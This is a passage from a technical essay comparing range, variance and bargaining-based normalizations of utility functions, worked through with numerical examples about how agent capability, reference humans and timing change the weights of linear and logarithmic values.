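The article omits the factor √n, which doesn't affect the result because it is the same for every theory. Equal distances therefore mean equal standard deviations, and variance normalization follows.

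This result depends on how one measures distance. Euclidean distance, or the ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences. Under it, the nearest indifferent theory gives every option the median rating, so equal say means an equal mean absolute deviation from the median. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute difference. Under it, the nearest indifferent theory gives every option the rating halfway between the best and worst, at a distance of half the range, so range normalization gives equal say by this standard.

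Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that Euclidean distance is not obviously the right measure of distance. Its distinguishing feature is that it treats all directions in the space alike, and they allow that mathematical taste might lead someone to choose a different measure. This is a weak reason to prefer variance to the range, since the choice can change a value's weight by a factor of hundreds, as the calculations below show.

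The argument is more decisive against mean-max normalization. One theory might rate most options close to the best and a few as terrible, while its mirror image rates most close to the worst and a few as wonderful. The two are equally far from indifference under all three norms, but mean-max normalization stretches the first, because its average is close to its maximum, and compresses the second. A linear value resembles the second theory whenever a very capable agent has a few enormous options among many small ones.

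### Equal say as the expected worth of a vote

The other argument is based on the study of voting power, the chance that one vote will decide an election when nobody knows how the others will vote. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues replace that vote with a tiny extra credence, e, in some theory T. Suppose T rates A above B by g.

1. The rest of the person's credences already give A and B combined scores. The extra credence reverses their order only if B was ahead by less than about e × g.
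2. If every way of dividing the other credences is open, and small changes in them make small changes in the scores, the chance of such a narrow lead is proportional to e × g.
3. By T's own lights, each reversal is worth g.
4. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to e × g².

Averaging g² over all pairs of options gives twice the variance, so two theories with equal variance gain equally from the same small increase in credence. Without step 3, only the chance of changing the decision matters, so the method averages g instead of g² and equalizes the mean absolute difference between two randomly chosen options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the worth of a decision should count, since under utilitarianism it matters much less to decide correctly about a pinprick than about a million deaths.

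Step 3 needs a unit for g, which normalization was supposed to provide. They resolve this circularity by requiring the same scale for making decisions and for judging whether influence is equal. Given this requirement and their assumptions about ignorance, they prove that only variance normalization works.

Those assumptions fit poorly when agents differ greatly in power. One is that the chance of an option being available does not depend on which others are available, but someone who could give a galaxy to one cause could probably give it to another, so enormous options tend to be available together. Another is that relabelling the options would not change the probabilities of their combined scores. This is hard to accept when everyone can see beforehand that one option brings 8 billion times as many resources as another and that most value systems want resources. The proof supports variance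 as a neutral rule for someone who knows nothing about the options, but someone choosing between a human-realistic and an unboundedly capable agent does know something about them.

### What rare enormous options do to each scale

The measure determines how much variance softens the effect of capability. The figures in this part are original calculations. They assume that the human-realistic agent's options are spread evenly between zero and one share of resources, where a share is again one eight-billionth of the total. The unboundedly capable agent has the same spread, except that one option in a million reaches all 8×10⁹ shares. The table shows how many times larger each statistic is for the second agent, for the linear, square-root and logarithmic values.

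| Statistic | x | √x | ln(1 + x) | Linear value's loss of weight relative to the logarithmic one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 8×10⁹ | about 89,000 | 33 | 243 million-fold |
| Mean-max gap | 1.6×10¹⁰ | about 268,000 | 73 | 219 million-fold |
| Standard deviation | 2.8×10⁷ | 379 | 1.006 | 28 million-fold |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 32,000 | 1.46 | 1.0001 | 32,000-fold |

For the linear value, the standard deviation starts at 1/√12, about 0.29. One option in a million, lying 8×10⁹ shares away, adds 10⁻⁶ × (8×10⁹)² to the variance, which raises the standard deviation to about 8 million, 2.8×10⁷ times its starting value. The mean absolute deviation starts at 0.25 and grows by a factor of only 32,000, because the same option adds 10⁻⁶ × 8×10⁹ = 8,000 to it.

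In general, let a small fraction p of the options reach K shares. Leaving aside constants that depend on the ordinary options, and provided the rare options dominate the spread, a linear value's scale grows in proportion to

- K for the range,
- K√p for the standard deviation,
- Kp for the mean absolute deviation from the median.

These three measures of spread correspond to the distance norms of order 1, 2 and infinity. A norm of order n raises each difference to the power n, averages the results and takes the nth root. The rare options contribute pKⁿ to the average, which becomes K·p^(1/n) after taking the root. Order 1 gives Kp and order 2 gives K√p. As n grows without limit, p^(1/n) approaches 1 and the result approaches K, so the range does not depend on how rare the enormous options are.

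Using variance instead of range therefore reduces the linear value's own scale factor from 8 billion to 28 million. Its loss relative to the logarithmic value falls much less, from 243 million-fold to 28 million-fold, because the logarithmic value's standard deviation hardly changes while its range grows 33-fold. The choice of reference agent still matters when variance is used.

When an agent divides resources between these two values, the logarithmic value again gets y shares, where 1 + y is the linear value's scale divided by the logarithmic value's. On the human-realistic scale, the choice of measure hardly changes the result. The logarithmic value gets 0.44 of a share under the range, 0.46 under the standard deviation and 0.47 under the mean absolute deviation. When the agent divides all 8×10⁹ shares and the one-in-a-million options are included, the logarithmic value gets 351 million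 shares under the range, about 40 million under the standard deviation and about 47,000 under the mean absolute deviation. It then reaches 86%, 77% and 47% of its maximum.

An ordinary person with one share to divide would still give all of it to the logarithmic value under any of these unbounded scales. For the linear value to get any of it, the measure of the enormous options would have to be below about 10⁻²¹ under variance, or about one in 90 billion under the mean absolute deviation. Probably no one has a prior precise enough to say whether these options deserve more or less than 10⁻²¹.

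The chance of one in a million is only an example, and other measures over the options can reverse the comparison between the range and the variance. Suppose the unboundedly capable agent's options are spread evenly from zero to 8×10⁹ shares. The linear value's range and standard deviation then both grow 8×10⁹-fold. The logarithmic value's standard deviation grows only about fivefold, because nine tenths of the options lie within 2.3 units of its maximum of 22.8. The logarithmic value now gets 29% of all resources under variance, compared with 4.4% under the range. The linear value therefore loses more from the change of reference agent under variance here, because normalising by variance amplifies a value that rates most options nearly equally.

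Enormous options might also occur together in the same decision situation, as the earlier objection to the proof suggested. Suppose one situation in a million offers options spread evenly from zero to 8×10⁹ shares, and all the others offer at most one share. The broad version of the method averages the variance over situations, so the linear value's standard deviation is multiplied by 8 million instead of 28 million, and the multiplier still scales as K√p.

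Sophie's case also looks different when we put numbers into the measure. Suppose half of all options violate the absolutist theory, which gives that theory the least weight under variance. The gap between permitted and forbidden options is then two standard deviations. If one option in a million reaches a utilitarian extreme of ten billion lives, the utilitarian standard deviation is about 10 million lives. Lying gains 0.99 × 4/10⁷ and loses 0.01 × 2, so it is still wrong by a factor of about 50,000. It becomes right only if the extreme options have a measure below about 4×10⁻¹⁶. Variance moves the answer in the direction Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wanted, but it reaches the verdict they find obvious, that Sophie should lie, only if the measure gives almost no weight to options she could never take.

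### Copies and irrelevant details

Armstrong's work on these methods left him with doubts about variance. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, his options are policies, which are complete plans for how to act in every circumstance, and he counts each policy equally when there is no better rule. Adding an exact copy of a policy then changes the mean and the variance but cannot change the maximum or minimum. *Moral Uncertainty* replies that a copy should divide the original's measure instead of adding to it. This works for recognized copies, but it gives less guidance about options that are almost the same, or about how much measure to give each of two options that have little in common.

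Armstrong also raised a worry about details that don't matter to any value system, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. Suppose an agent will learn which of two situations it is in, each with probability 1/2, and then act. One value depends on the agent's action only in the first situation and another only in the second, with the same variance V in each case. A policy's expected utility weights each situation by 1/2, so both values have a variance of V/4 over all policies.

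Suppose the second situation comes in 100 equally likely versions that differ only in the colour of some ink. A policy can respond differently to each colour, so the second value's expected utility is now an average over 100 separate choices. Good and bad choices tend to cancel, and if each policy counts equally, the variance falls to V/400. The standard deviation becomes ten times smaller, so the second value gets ten times more weight. Its range does not change, because the best and worst policies each act the same way whatever the colour. Armstrong considered the standard deviation's sensitivity to such details a serious flaw, because it means that nobody can safely leave irrelevant facts out of a problem's description.

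Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a version of variance that avoids this result. They compute the variance within each decision situation and then average across situations. Each of the 100 versions has a probability of 1/200 and a variance of V, so together they contribute V/2, the same as the undivided situation. The ink example is a good reason not to compute variance over whole policies with equal weights, but it is not an objection to their method.

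Weighting policies equally also has strange effects when an agent is very powerful. Suppose a policy assigns each share either to a given value or to something else, and every possible assignment counts equally. With one share, the linear value's standard deviation is 0.5. With 8×10⁹ shares, almost every assignment gives the value close to half of them, so the standard deviation is only about 45,000. The logarithmic value's standard deviation shrinks from 0.35 to about 0.00001, because these assignments are nearly equally good by its measure. Its weight relative to the linear value therefore rises 2.8 billion-fold, more than ten times the rise when values are normalized by their range. Greater capability can thus reduce a value's standard deviation, but it cannot reduce the range as long as the old options remain available.

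A commenter on Armstrong's post defended variance on practical grounds. Nobody can list every policy available to a complex agent, but sampling some of them is enough to estimate the variance, whereas the best and worst policies may be very hard to find. This advantage holds for ordinary options but disappears in the one-in-a-million example, where a random sample of 10,000 options has a 99% chance of containing none of the enormous ones. The estimate would then be close to the human-realistic standard deviation of 0.29, when the true standard deviation is 8 million.

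Another suggestion in that discussion was to replace the uniform measure with one obtained by picking a competing theory at random and following the policy that theory ranks highest. Copies then make no difference. But when two values compete for the same stock of resources, each gets either everything or nothing under this measure. Each value's standard deviation is then the same fraction of its range, so variance normalization gives the same result as range normalization and is just as sensitive to capability.

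### Exaggerated preferences

When people report their own utilities, they can sometimes gain influence by misreporting them, depending on the normalization method. Range normalization limits this by fixing everyone's best and worst options at 1 and 0, but people can still exaggerate the utilities in between. Someone whose true utilities for four options are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 could report 1, 1, 0 and 0, which would give them five times as much influence over the choice between the two middle options. They would lose their influence over the choice between the top two and between the bottom two, but the trade may be worthwhile.

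Armstrong mentions in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that Cotton-Barratt found variance normalization resistant to such lying if the person does not know what the others prefer. This follows from the vote argument. The chance that a report swings a decision from B to A is proportional to the gap between A and B in the report, and the benefit is the gap between them in the person's true utilities. Averaged over all pairs of options, the product of these gaps is twice the covariance between the reported and true utilities, a measure of how closely they move together. Among reports with the same variance, the covariance is greatest when the reported utilities are the true ones on a different scale.

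When the range is fixed, a person does best by reporting 1 for every option that is better than average and 0 for every option that is worse, which turns the procedure into approval voting. In the example, this exaggeration raises the person's expected benefit by 15% under range normalization but lowers it by 17% under variance normalization, because the exaggerated report has a larger standard deviation and so gets a smaller weight. Fixing the mean absolute deviation from the median is the method that reacts least to rare, enormous options, but it also rewards misreporting, because a person does best by putting all the emphasis on whichever option is furthest from average.

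*Moral Uncertainty* sets the problem aside for a person who is weighing moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues point out that theories aren't agents and cannot conceal their rankings, so a decision-maker who misstates a theory deceives only herself. This is a good answer for Sophie, but it doesn't help a group of people who each describe their own preferences, because they can misstate them to one another.

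Under variance, members of such a group do best by reporting their values honestly only if the measure matches the real chances that each option will be at stake. People who follow politics or know their neighbours can often guess which options the group will face, and a scale set for an unboundedly capable agent makes that knowledge very useful. Suppose someone with linear values knows that the group will only ever divide a single share, while the official measure gives a weight of one in a million to options that reach 8×10⁹ shares. If they pretend not to care about anything beyond one share, their standard deviation drops from 8 million to 0.29. Their influence over the actual decision rises 28 million-fold under variance, compared with 8 billion-fold under the range and 32,000-fold under the mean absolute deviation. They would gain nothing by pretending if the measure covered only the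 options that the group could face.

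## Whose capability counts, and whether it should

"Human-realistic" can describe agents whose powers differ a million-fold. In the 2019 exchange, Dai asked Armstrong which human he meant: the person whose values the method is weighing, a typical human, or the most capable human alive. Armstrong chose the first, so on his view the scale for each preference runs from the worst to the best that this person could do for it.

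### Three candidate humans

This example again uses the linear value u = x and the logarithmic value v = ln(1 + y), with equal credence in each. An AI system divides all 8×10⁹ shares between the two values. The person whose values it weighs controls a tenth of a share, a typical human controls one share, and the most capable human controls a million. These holdings are invented, and the calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.

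| Reference human | Gap for u | Gap for v | Shares that v receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person concerned | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| A typical human | 1 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| The most capable human | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | about 72,000 |

A more capable reference human thus favours v.

Using each person's own capability also changes how much each person's values count. Suppose two people have linear values that compete for the same resources, and one controls a tenth of a share while the other controls 1,000. A share then counts 10,000 times as much on the poorer person's scale, and the AI system gives everything to the poorer person's cause. If both values are logarithmic, the gaps are 0.095 and 6.9, and the poorer person gets about 98.6% of a large stock. The method favors people who can do less, which some might welcome as redistribution, but it ignores how badly off people are, so a penniless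 official who can redirect a national budget would count for very little.

Using a typical human as the reference agent puts everybody on one scale, so people with the same values count equally. But, as described earlier, a scale built for one share leaves v with almost nothing when an AI system divides the universe. Using the most capable human also gives a common scale, but then a change in that one person's capability affects everyone's weights. If the holder of a million shares lost half of them, v's allotment would fall from about 72,000 shares to about 38,000, even though nobody's values had changed.

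What a person can achieve also depends on what everyone else does. Armstrong assumed that other agents do what they would have done anyway. In this setup, the person almost certainly acts as usual, but has a tiny chance of following the best policy for a given preference and another tiny chance of following the worst. The gap is the difference in expected utility between these two unlikely cases. If everyone else joined in instead, each person's best outcome would be what humanity could achieve together, and the human-realistic gap would be far closer to the unbounded one.

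Holding other people's actions fixed matters most for values with diminishing returns that many people already serve. Suppose v depends on the total area of protected forest, and other people already devote 999 shares to it. One more share raises v from ln 1,000 to ln 1,001, a gap of 0.001 instead of 0.69, which makes v's weight almost 700 times larger. Someone dividing a single share between u and v would then give half to each. With a gap of 0.69, they would give v nothing, because the forest already has far more than 0.44 of a share, the point beyond which giving to u adds more on that scale. Holding other people's actions fixed therefore matches the scale to the difference one person makes.

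How the assumption treats influence is less clear. A gifted politician achieves almost everything through other people. If those people do exactly what they would have done anyway, the politician's gap is no larger than anyone else's. If they keep their characters but respond to speeches, the gap could be enormous.

### From a single decision to every conceivable option

Philosophers of moral uncertainty face the same choice when they decide which options to normalize over. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define an option as something the decision-maker has the power to make true at a given time, so any set of options describes some agent's capability.

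Lockhart's method is narrow, so its reference agent is the person facing the decision, with the powers they have at that moment. Broad normalization by the range averages the ranges of all the decisions the person might face, weighting each decision by its prior probability. Sepielli suggested normalizing over all conceivable options. Those options would suit an agent even more capable than the unbounded agent, since people can conceive of things that physics rules out.

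The next table applies these option sets to u and v. It assumes someone who nearly always divides a single share but has a one-in-a-million chance in each decision of dividing all 8×10⁹. The last row assumes conceivable options extend to 10¹⁰⁰ shares.

| Option set | v's part of one share | v's part of all 8×10⁹ shares |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.44 of it | 351 million |
| Broad (average range) | all of it | about 11,500 |
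| All physically possible options | all of it | 351 million |
| All conceivable options | all of it | all of them |

Only narrow normalization brings both values above half of their maximum in both decisions, because it always fits the scale to the available resources. Averaging ranges weights enormous decisions by their probability. These decisions raise the linear gap from 1 to about 8,000 and leave the logarithmic gap almost unchanged. A single range over all options does not account for how rare the enormous ones are.

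Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out another difficulty with Sepielli's suggestion. On many moral views, an option's rating depends on what else is available. Peitler and Schlag repeat Sen's example of a dinner guest who might leave the last apple in the basket but take the same apple if there were a second one. Taking that apple has no single rating, so it has no definite place in a pool of all conceivable options. Averaging over separate decisions avoids the problem because it rates each option alongside the alternatives available in that decision.

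### Why narrow sets produce cycles

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that narrow normalization can lead to cyclic choices with an example of three theories and three options.

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, narrow normalization gives each theory's better option a 1 and its worse option a 0, however far apart they were. The calculation becomes a vote in which each theory has as many votes as it has credence:

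- Between A and B, theories R and T favour B, which wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
- Between B and C, theories R and S favour C, which wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
- Between C and A, theories S and T favour A, which wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

A person who starts with A would swap it for B, then B for C, then C for A. If each swap cost a small fee, they would end up back with A and less money. Sepielli had raised this objection against Lockhart's method. The proof extends it to every narrow method based on a statistic such as the range or the variance, because with two options all such statistics depend only on the gap between the two.

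A fixed scale removes the cycle. All three theories have ratings that run from 0 to 2, so range normalization over the full set treats them alike. The totals are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, and they don't change when an option is removed. C now beats A in a direct choice, even though theories with 60% of the credence rank A above C, because R puts C two steps above A while S and T put A only one step above C. Narrow normalization discards this difference in step size whenever B is missing.

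Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the cycles a reason to reject narrow normalization, though not necessarily a decisive one. Matching the reference agent to whoever acts gave the most balanced divisions of resources, but the cycles limit this approach too, because someone who redoes the matching for every decision is using narrow normalization and can be led into the same cycles.

### The set of alternatives in relative utilitarianism

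Economists who derive range normalization from axioms usually assume one set of alternatives for everybody. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) showed that range normalization is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. According to *Intergenerational Equity and the Discount Rate for Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Mertens and Rubinchik, 2006), the 1999 paper stressed that users should normalize over a universal set containing "all alternatives that are feasible and just". For public projects, Mertens and Rubinchik take this set to include every policy that any government agency might consider, not only the proposals under discussion. The reference agent is then something like a government that acts within the limits of justice.

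Restricting the set to alternatives that are just can change weights as much as changing the agent's power does. The value with logarithmic gains and linear losses is again an example. If creating suffering on purpose is unjust, the restriction removes the bad end of this value's scale. Its unbounded gap shrinks from about 8 billion to 22.8, so its weight rises 351 million-fold, while the weight of hedonic utilitarianism only doubles. But moral theories disagree about what is just, so someone unsure which theory is right must settle part of that question before applying the restriction.

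Another restriction, which needs no theory of justice, is to measure each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, the set of options where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) do this in *Quantifying Inefficiency*. They note that Arrow called the zero-one rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because adding an alternative that is worse for everyone can change the result. Restricting the range to the frontier excludes deliberate suffering as long as no value system favours it. But capability still matters. When u and v compete for a stock of resources, the frontier runs from giving u everything to giving v everything, so the gaps do not change.

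Peitler and Schlag criticize a version of relative utilitarianism that normalizes over whatever alternatives the planner considers relevant, because a planner who picks them carefully could justify nearly any decision. Choosing the reference human gives the planner similar power. In the example above, that choice moved v's allotment from a twentieth of a share to 72,000 shares.

### Two people with the same values

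Dai objected to Armstrong's choice of the person's own capability, arguing that an AI system should not obtain different values from two humans who differ only in what they are able to do. Twins might agree about everything and both be evenly divided between u and v, while one controls a tenth of a share and the other a million shares. An AI system that learned its values from the first twin would give v a twentieth of a share out of 8 billion, and one that learned from the second would give v 72,000 shares.

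The axioms behind relative utilitarianism rule this out when everyone is measured over the same alternatives. In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) consider a planner who can move one percentage point of probability from Ann's worst alternative to her best, but only by moving one point from Ben's best to his worst. Under three axioms, the planner must be indifferent to this exchange, whatever Ann and Ben prefer. One of the axioms, anonymity, requires treating everyone equally. If each twin's best and worst came from a separate list, the result would no longer apply. Börgers and Choo offer their axioms as a description of a planner's choices, not as ethical principles, so their theorem supports Dai only if one already thinks the planner ought to choose this way.

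Equal treatment can also require different weights for people with identical preferences. Mertens and Rubinchik consider generations who share the utility function

u(c) = c^(1−ρ)/(1 − ρ),

where c is consumption and ρ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Consumption per person grows at a rate γ, and policy can only move it within a fixed percentage band around the trend. Adding up the generations' raw utilities discounts future consumption at the rate ργ, which is 6% a year if ρ is 3 and growth is 2%. They regard rates this high as incompatible with treating future generations equally. Normalizing each generation's utility over its own band lowers the rate to γ, or 2%.

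After a century of such growth, people consume about 7.4 times as much as today, and an extra unit of consumption adds only 1/403 as much raw utility as it does now. But the range of utility that policy can affect has also shrunk by a factor of about 55, so normalization multiplies that generation's weight by the same factor. After normalization, the extra unit counts about 1/7.4 as much as a unit today.

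This is a good reason to let circumstances affect the scale when policy cannot change them. No government today can give people in the next century this century's consumption levels. Dai's twins are different, because the AI system could do exactly as much for one as for the other, whatever they currently own.

Armstrong replied that the gap should measure how much a preference gains when a person switches from working against it to working for it. All the effects of that switch count, so the gap is huge for a person who is about to program an AI system. He compared this to an AI system that considers whether to maximize each utility function, then sets the difference between maximizing it and not maximizing it equal for all of them.

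This works well for a programmer who will decide how to use all 8×10⁹ shares, because the scale fits the stock and v gets its 351 million shares. But suppose the programmer has a twin with the same values, an ordinary job and one share. An AI system that learned from the twin would give v only 0.44 of a share. If the twin had one chance in a million of getting the programmer's job, v would receive about 11,500 shares. So the human-realistic agent is nearly unbounded for some people and ordinary for others, and a slight change in someone's career prospects can move them far along the range between the two.

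The results are even stranger when the AI system combines several people's values. Suppose the programmer and a neighbour with one share have linear values that favour different uses of the universe. The programmer's gap is 8 billion times the neighbour's, so each share counts 8 billion times as much on the neighbour's scale, and the AI system devotes everything to the neighbour's preferred use. A programmer who understood the method would therefore have a strong reason not to use it.

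On a better reading of Armstrong's picture, the AI system asks its question about everyone's utility functions. The difference between "yes" and "no" then depends on what the system can do, which is the same for every person. Twins with identical values therefore receive identical scales, which fully answers Dai's objection. However, the reference agent is now the AI system instead of the human, and for a very powerful system the scale is close to the unbounded one.

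### The slug and the galactic republic

Armstrong had defended counting power in an earlier LessWrong post, *Gains from trade*. It describes a New Republic that spans the galaxy meeting a slug that may own one leaf. If a method scales their utilities without regard to power and weights them equally, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production goes to satisfying the slug. Armstrong thought the Republic would never accept this. He added that equal weights make no sense anyway, because the Republic's preferences already combine those of countless individuals.

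The point about individuals is a reason to weight the Republic by its population, regardless of its power. The point about acceptance does concern power, because the Republic can leave. A method that needs the consent of both strong and weak parties has to offer the strong ones a better outcome than they could get alone.

Armstrong's proposal was the Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution. It treats a trade as an exchange of influence, in which each party lets the other's utility function affect its own decisions. The method has four steps:

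1. Find the default point, the outcome if the parties make no deal, and set both utilities to 0 there.
2. For each party, find the best outcome it could reach if it controlled the other's decisions as well as its own.
3. Rescale each utility function so that this outcome has a value of 1.
4. Choose the outcome with the highest sum.

The slug would gain a galaxy's resources by controlling the Republic, so the method divides the slug's utility by an enormous number. It multiplies the Republic's utility by an enormous number, because the Republic would gain only one leaf by controlling the slug. The Republic's utility then dominates the sum. If both utilities are linear in leaves, the slug loses the leaf it had.

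For linear values, the Mutual Worth solution exactly reverses the effect of range normalization based on each person's own capability. If two people control m and n shares, range normalization divides their utilities by m and n respectively, while the Mutual Worth solution divides them by n and m. When the two compete for the same resources, range normalization gives everything to the poorer person, while the Mutual Worth solution gives everything to the richer one. Power therefore lowers a person's weight under one of Armstrong's proposals and raises it under the other.

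### Bob's 1.9 units

Dai replied to the post with an example in which neither party has more power. Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice's utility is linear: a units give her a utility of a. Bob's utility from b units is

- b, up to one unit,
- 1 + (b − 1)/9, between 1 and 1.9 units,
- 1.1, beyond that.

If Alice controlled both units, her utility would rise from 1 to 2, a gain of 1, so her scale stays as it is. If Bob controlled both, his utility would rise only from 1 to 1.1, so the method multiplies his utility by 10. After rescaling, each further unit between 1 and 1.9 is worth 10/9 to Bob and 1 to Alice. The sum of their rescaled utilities therefore rises as resources move to Bob, until he has 1.9 units and Alice has 0.1. He gains 1 and she loses 0.9.

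Alice thus gives nine tenths of what she owned to Bob, who hardly wanted it, and gets nothing in return. Bob's curve gives him the advantage. Because extra resources do so little for him, controlling Alice is worth little to him, and the method magnifies small stakes.

Starting the scale at the default point makes this worse because it leaves out Bob's first unit, which provides most of his utility. Suppose we instead apply range normalization to the whole stock of two units, starting from nothing. Alice's gap is 2 and Bob's is 1.1. Each unit is then worth 0.5 to Alice, while Bob's first unit is worth 0.91 to him and his second 0.10. Each of them ends up with one unit, the amount they brought.

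The bias does not depend on the sharp bend in Dai's curve. If Bob's utility is ln(1 + b) and each owns one unit, he ends up with 1.47 units and Alice with 0.53. As the amount each owns grows, Bob's share approaches 72% of the total.

Armstrong accepted the calculation but thought the problem was how little Bob could gain from control, which diminishing returns are only one cause of. A steep rise in utility at the right point can also help a party. If Alice's utility jumped to 2 at 1.05 units and stayed there, she would end up with 1.05 units and Bob with 0.95. In another of his examples, a person with $1,000 can take everything from a person with $1,100 if the poorer one values losing everything at −1, the richer one values it at −0.5, and each values winning everything at 1. He meant this to show that the method doesn't always favour the powerful, but it also shows that the method doesn't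 reliably measure power.

Even the slug can gain if it wants very little. Suppose half a leaf more would fully satisfy it, and the Republic's utility is linear in leaves. On the rescaled utility functions, that half leaf is worth 1 to the slug and 0.5 to the Republic, so the slug gets it. The amounts are small only because, under this method, no party can lose more utility than it could have gained by controlling the other. A commenter pointed out that agents who expected to bargain this way would have a reason to change their preferences so that they cared very little about anything they did not expect to control.

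When both parties are linear, a tiny difference in wealth determines who gets all the resources. Suppose Alice owns 1.01 units and Carol owns 1. Alice's scale is based on Carol's 1 unit and Carol's on Alice's 1.01, so Alice has slightly more weight and takes all the resources. Another commenter noticed that Alice should therefore refuse if someone offers her 0.10 units beforehand on condition that Carol receives 0.12. The offer would make both richer, but Carol would then own 1.12 units to Alice's 1.11 and would take everything.

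Armstrong defended the possibility of loss by considering someone who doesn't know whom they will meet. If every bargain is as likely as its mirror image, with the gains and losses exchanged, the method with the highest sum gives this person the best expected result. Dai answered with an asymmetrical case. Alice is equally likely to meet Carol, who is now slightly richer than she is, or Dave, who owns almost nothing, and all three have linear utility. She either loses everything or gains very little. Armstrong replied that his argument assumed complete ignorance about the other party, and that in real trades, which involve many goods, the same person may be hard to satisfy in one bargain and easy to satisfy in the next. But as another commenter objected, the argument adds utilities that the method has scaled differently in each encounter. A higher total therefore need not mean that Alice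 is better off by her own measure.

Armstrong also allowed for a version limited to outcomes at least as good as the default for both parties. In Dai's example, that version leaves Alice and Bob with one unit each. It also answers the Republic's complaint, since no party can do worse than it would by leaving. This protection matters to people who have resources and can refuse a deal. It gives no reason to count power when one person weighs several moral theories, because theories have no resources and cannot refuse a deal.

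## When the scale is fixed, and what happens if achievable outcomes change

What a person can achieve changes over a lifetime as they inherit money, win office, lose their health, or learn that something they hoped for is impossible. A scale based on achievable outcomes changes too, so Dai's objection about twins with unequal powers also applies to one person at two dates. As before, an AI system divides all 8×10⁹ shares between the linear value u and the logarithmic value v. If it sets the scale while the person controls one share, v gets 0.44 of a share, but if it waits until they have built up a million, v gets about 72,000, even though the person's values are the same on both dates.

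In the 2019 exchange, Dai asked Armstrong whether to keep redoing the normalization as knowledge improves, fix it at the present, or do it while pretending to know less than one does. Armstrong answered that the procedure is completely time-inconsistent, meaning that the same values get different weights at different times, so he would do it only once, at a specific time. Dai objected that people would almost certainly regret this, and took that as a strong sign that something was wrong with the idea.

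### One day and ten years

Armstrong defended his answer with two utility functions. The first, u, will settle at either 0 or 1 within the next day, and after that it can change by at most 10⁻¹⁰. The second, v, becomes 1 if the person performs the same action every day for ten years, and is otherwise 0.

Someone who normalizes now finds a gap of 1 for both u and v. Two days later, the gap for u is at most 2×10⁻¹⁰, while the gap for v is still 1 if the person has kept up the daily action. Normalizing then instead of now therefore raises the weight of u relative to v at least 5 billion-fold. If the person has missed a day and cannot start again, the gap for v is zero and v drops out of the comparison.

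A decision can be added to Armstrong's example, which contains none. (The calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.) Suppose the person has 51% credence in u and 49% in v. On the third day, they can raise u from its lowest remaining value to its highest, but only by skipping the daily action and so losing v for good. Skipping the action loses 0.49 on either day's scale. It gains only 0.51 × 2×10⁻¹⁰ on the first day's scale but 0.51 on the third day's, so a person using the third day's scale gives up the ten-year project for one five-billionth of what was at stake for u on the first day. Daily renormalization would rescale whatever remained of u to a full unit each day, and the project would have to survive more than 3,600 such days.

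A person who foresaw this would give up a lot to prevent it. On the first day's scale, the project is worth 0.49 and having u settle at 1 instead of 0 is worth 0.51. The person would therefore accept a cut of up to 96 percentage points in the chance that u settles at 1 in exchange for a device that locked in the first day's scale. On the third day, the same person would give something up to have the device removed.

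Armstrong replied that any method based on differences in future expected value has this feature. One could normalize from an idealized past moment, behind a kind of veil of ignorance, but that still means picking a time, even if it is counterfactual. He added that "regret" does not have quite its usual meaning here, because the conflict is between different weightings of preferences that the person holds throughout.

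The last point is partly right. Someone who keeps the first day's scale has nothing to regret on the third day, because by that scale the project is still worth far more than the little u that remains. They would feel regret only if they thought the third day's scale was the right one for that day. But the case for range normalization supports that view, because if fairness between values requires equal gaps on the first day, it is hard to see why it would not require them on the third. Armstrong gave no reason to prefer one date, even though which value prevails in the example depends on the date. Dai's objection is therefore stronger against the choice of date than against keeping a single scale.

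### Why a single scale does better

There is a good argument for normalizing only once. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies an agent that makes a series of decisions for several principals with different utility functions. If the principals share the same beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem implies that a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that stay fixed over time. This result also applies to one person who is unsure between moral theories, since that person has only one set of beliefs about the facts.

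A two-year example shows what can be lost by changing the weights. Someone has one share to divide this year and 1,000 next year, and cannot carry anything over. They give equal credence to two values. The linear value counts the total number of shares it receives. The logarithmic value adds up ln(1 + y) for each year, where y is the number of shares it receives that year, as a value concerned with each year's comfort might. Under the first method, the person renormalizes each year over that year's stock. Under the second, they set one scale at the start from the best and worst totals over both years.

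| Method | Shares to v, first year | Shares to v, second year | Total u | Total v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scale each year | 0.44 | 143.7 | 856.8 | 5.34 |
| One scale for both years | 1 | 130.7 | 869.3 | 5.57 |

The single scale is better for both values. Under yearly renormalization, the last bit of resources given to v adds utility at a rate of 0.69 per share in the first year but only 0.007 in the second. Since the timing of u's resources doesn't affect its utility, both values benefit if v gets a little more in the first year and much less in the second. Fitting the scale to the available resources produced balanced results for a single division, but refitting it over a series of divisions wastes resources.

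However, the person in this example had to know at the start that 1,000 shares were coming. If they had fixed the scale using only the first year's share, v would have received 0.44 of a share each year and reached a total of 0.73, about a tenth of its maximum. That result is also Pareto-optimal. Efficiency requires keeping the weights fixed but doesn't determine what they should be.

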